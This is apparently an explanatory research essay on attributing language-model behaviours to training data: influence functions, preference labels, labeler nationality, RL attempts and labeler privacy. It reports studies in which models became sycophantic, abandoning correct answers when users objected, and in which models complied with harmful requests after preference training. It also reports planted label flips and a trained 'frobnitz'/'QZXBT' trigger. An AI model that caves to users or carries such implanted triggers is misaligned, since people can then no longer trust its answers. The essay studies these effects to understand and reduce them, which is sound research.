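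Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, studied chains of thought directly. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model on about 17,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, then estimated how much each one raised the probability of correct answers. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, while easy coding tasks helped most with code. When they adjusted the training mixture accordingly, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, or about three more correct answers out of 30. Its score on a coding test rose by only 1.5 points.

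The researchers also scored single sentences by deleting a sentence from an example and recalculating the example's influence. Passages exploring another approach after reaching the right answer were helpful, although other researchers regard them as overthinking. In mathematics, the most influential words were logical connectors in ordinary language. Labelers who write solutions choose such connectors and decide when to try a second approach, so their habits could plausibly affect a model's reasoning.

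The study does not show that labelers leave traces, because R1 wrote the examples and f measured correct answers. To look for a labeler's style, a researcher would have to choose a different f, such as how often the chain of thought uses a particular connector. Kou and colleagues also cut each example off at 4,096 tokens when calculating influence, which would leave out the end of a long chain of thought.

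### What labelers' choices have in common

For comparisons, researchers can examine the labels before anyone trains a model on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data into a few recognizable parts, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

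P(first answer chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means people tend to choose answers with the feature, even after accounting for length. The feature may not have caused the choice, but a model can learn the association either way.

Labelers in different datasets favored opposite behaviors. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's early data from American crowdworkers, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. The two groups had different instructions and purposes as well as different members, so the contrast is weak evidence that where labelers live affects their preferences.

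Movva and colleagues also looked for national differences in Community Alignment, which comes from the five-country project by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Five features had effects that varied significantly by country. The clearest difference concerned layout rather than politics, specifically answers in loose prose without an outline or template. Another concerned traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. The researchers did not publish the size or direction of these differences, and they used only English conversations, so the participants from France or Brazil may not be typical of their countries. Still, the results are direct evidence that country can predict what people reward.

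Such results are easy to misinterpret. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, yet 75% of the dataset's labelers described themselves as center or left-leaning. They seem to have marked these answers down because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject, and an outsider might then wrongly infer that the labelers were hostile to environmentalism.

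A developer could use such methods to compare vendors before training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that its *predictive data debugging* forecast which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9 against what the model then learned (1 would be a perfect forecast). Running the forecast separately on each vendor's labels would show whether the labels' expected effects differ.

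### Single labels and whole sources

Attribution works best when a few examples cause the behavior. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reversed some preference labels to favor long or sycophantic answers. Influence functions were better at detecting the altered labels than the other methods tested. But the researchers knew which biases to look for because they had planted them.

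Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a behavior that nobody planted. After DPO, the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire represented this change as a direction in the model's internal activity, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched that direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63%.

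Twenty models had written the answers in those pairs. Removing the answers from the four most problematic models reduced the behavior by 84%. This is the closest precedent for removing a vendor's labels, although Goodfire chose the four models after seeing their scores and doesn't say how many pairs it removed.

The same ranking method failed on Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, and removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs did little to lower it. Only 11 of the examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the behavior.

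The source was visible only when the teacher models were compared. In half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. Each pair apparently contributed a little to the behavior, and none looked suspicious by itself.

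A workforce's taste would probably be just as hard to find by ranking individual labels. In the example of groups A and B, a vote for formal wording looks the same from either group. The groups differ only in how often they cast that vote, so a researcher has to compare all of one group's labels with all of the other's.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that tracing behaviors to SFT data can be just as hard. They trained a version of Olmo 3 on a 1% sample of its SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and looked for the sources of seven behaviors, including a liberal lean, answers favorable to the Chinese Communist Party, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly all of them, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that attribution ranked highest worked no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful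 requests.

About 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use the phrase less. Training on coding problems alone also produced a liberal lean. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act like a typical chatbot, and that SFT of almost any kind brought out all of the chatbot's habits. If so, a labeler's examples could trigger a political lean without expressing one. The experiment was small and trained only an addition to the weights, so full-scale SFT might have different effects.

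The methods did work when the cause was concentrated. In a test that mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the examples that another model picked out as the worst reduced this rate to zero. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for random removal.

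Whether researchers conclude that labelers made a model sycophantic also depends on how they define sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three other tests of sycophancy at successive stages of training and found that pretraining and SFT largely establish the behavior, while preference training often adds little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

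### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so removing one example slightly changes the model and therefore its later attempts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates an attempt's direct effect on the weights from its indirect effect on later attempts. It also shows why judging each round alone can mislead. In a simulated landing task, some actions that seemed harmful at first improved the final result.

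Their method estimates both effects. In simulations of two walking or running robots, its estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. These correlations are far below those Koh and colleagues found for simple classifiers. Leaving out the indirect effect made almost no difference, though the comparison covered only two rounds of training. Methods like these can still make training more efficient. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution to filter a language model's attempts for this purpose, but such filtering can be useful without accurately identifying what caused a behavior.

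Nautiyal tested whether attribution could find a known cause of a language model's behavior. A small Qwen model learned to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then through extra reward for some of its early attempts. The rewarded attempts helped cause this behavior. In a closely matched setup, retraining without them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

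Attribution scores found the training steps that contained these attempts at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without any information about "QZXBT", worked about as well. Results for individual attempts also varied between runs. Only the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed consistently toward the behavior, which suggests that researchers may do better to examine single words than whole responses.

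Labelers affect a model's behavior through a longer chain of causes. Their worked solutions influence the model that writes the first attempts, and their comparisons may train the reward model that scores those attempts, so different comparisons could change every score. A developer who found the attempt from which a model learned a habit would still need to trace the attempt's wording to SFT examples, or its score to particular comparisons, to identify the labelers responsible.

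### A direct test of a workforce effect

A developer could avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison before collecting the labels. It would hire teams in several countries, give every team the same prompts, and randomly assign those prompts to labelers within each team. When labelers compare candidate answers, every team would see the same ones. To test effects on reasoning, the labelers would also write worked solutions, since these give them the most control over the chain of thought.

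| Feature of the test | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Same prompts and candidate answers in every country | Differences in the questions |
| One fixed set of guidelines | Differences in the instructions |
| Same screening, time limits and rules on using chatbots | Differences in selection, haste or pasted text |
| Two randomly divided teams within each country | Differences between individuals |
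| Several training runs for each team | Randomness in training |
| Outcomes chosen in advance | Chance findings among many measurements |

The developer would store each label with a code for the labeler, the labeler's country, the date and the version of the guidelines. It would then train the same base model on each team's work and measure the results after SFT, after preference optimization and after training with verifiable rewards, to see whether an early trace survives. It might measure the rate of contractions, the share of the chain of thought in each language, and the stance on a fixed list of questions, with separate measurements for answers and chains of thought.

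Choosing outcomes in advance matters because a model's output contains so many words that a researcher could test. If a researcher tests 100 words that have no connection to the labelers' country, about five will appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Nobody can randomly assign people to a country, so a team in Nairobi may also be younger or better educated than one in Ohio. The test would then measure the effect of hiring that team, which may be all the developer needs to know, rather than the effect of being Kenyan. Separating nationality from age would require teams of similar ages, or enough labelers to compare people of the same age.

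The number of ratings needed depends on the difference one hopes to detect. To distinguish two groups that choose a wording with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each group has to provide about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 52.4% from 50% takes about 6,800 independent ratings per group, while telling the hypothetical 60% from 45% would take only about 170.

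Ratings by the same person are not independent, which makes the number of labelers crucial. If K people give m ratings each, and two ratings by one person have a correlation of ρ, the ratings are worth:

K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent ratings

Suppose ρ is 0.02. Forty labelers, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, could provide the equivalent of at most 2,000 independent ratings, however many they gave. Four hundred labelers giving 25 ratings each, or 10,000 in total, could provide the equivalent of about 6,800 independent ratings. Different labelers would also rate the same prompts, so the developer needs many prompts to generalize beyond the ones it used.

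Labels for two countries would then be fairly cheap. If each rating took two minutes and labelers earned $15 an hour, 20,000 ratings would cost about $10,000. Worked solutions would cost much more.

Repeated training could be the larger expense. Nautiyal trained the same model three times with identical settings, and the resulting models produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. With only one run per country, researchers could easily mistake variation like this for a national difference. If the standard deviation between runs were as large as the difference between countries, a test with the same error rates would need about 16 runs per country. Using small models would make this affordable, though the results might not hold for large ones.

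The runs should also use different random halves of each country's labelers. Otherwise, even 16 runs would show only that two particular teams differ. The difference between halves from one country indicates how much variation comes from individuals, and a national effect should be clearly larger than that. Repeating the test with looser guidelines would show how much the original guidelines had suppressed these differences.

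Such a test would also show how accurate attribution methods are. The developer could use each method to predict how much the model would change if one country's labels replaced another's, then compare the predictions with the retrained models.

### Labelers' privacy

The records that make this test possible could also reveal who the labelers are. Movva and colleagues could compare countries because Community Alignment lists a code for each annotator, along with their age, gender, education and politics. Removing names does not make such data anonymous. In experiments by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, a model apparently used unusual combinations of traits to identify individual raters.

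Individual labelers are most exposed when their group is small. Only one respondent to OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labelers seems to have come from Zimbabwe, so an analysis of "Zimbabwean labelers" would have revealed that person's opinions to anyone who knew who they were. The risk is greater when the labels concern religion, sexuality or politics, because in some countries a labeler's opinions on these subjects could cause them trouble at home as well as at work.

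Attribution also gives employers a new way to monitor workers. Koh and colleagues suggest using influence estimates to divide credit among crowdworkers, and a vendor could use the same scores to cut the pay of labelers whose judgments differ from the majority's. Labelers who expected this might stop giving their own opinions, which would hide the differences the test is meant to detect.

A test can reduce these risks and still make its main comparison. The vendor could keep workers' names and give the developer only a random code and a country for each worker. Researchers would need age or education only to separate their effects from those of nationality, and could record them in broad bands. They could publish results only for groups above a minimum size, and agree in advance that nobody may use the scores to decide a worker's pay or future assignments. Outside researchers could send their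 analyses to the developer to run, and receive totals without seeing individual labels.

These protections make independent checking harder, because an outsider who sees only totals has to trust the developer's record of who labeled what, including whether the person behind a German account was in Germany. An independent auditor with access to the vendor's records could check a sample of accounts without publishing anyone's identity.
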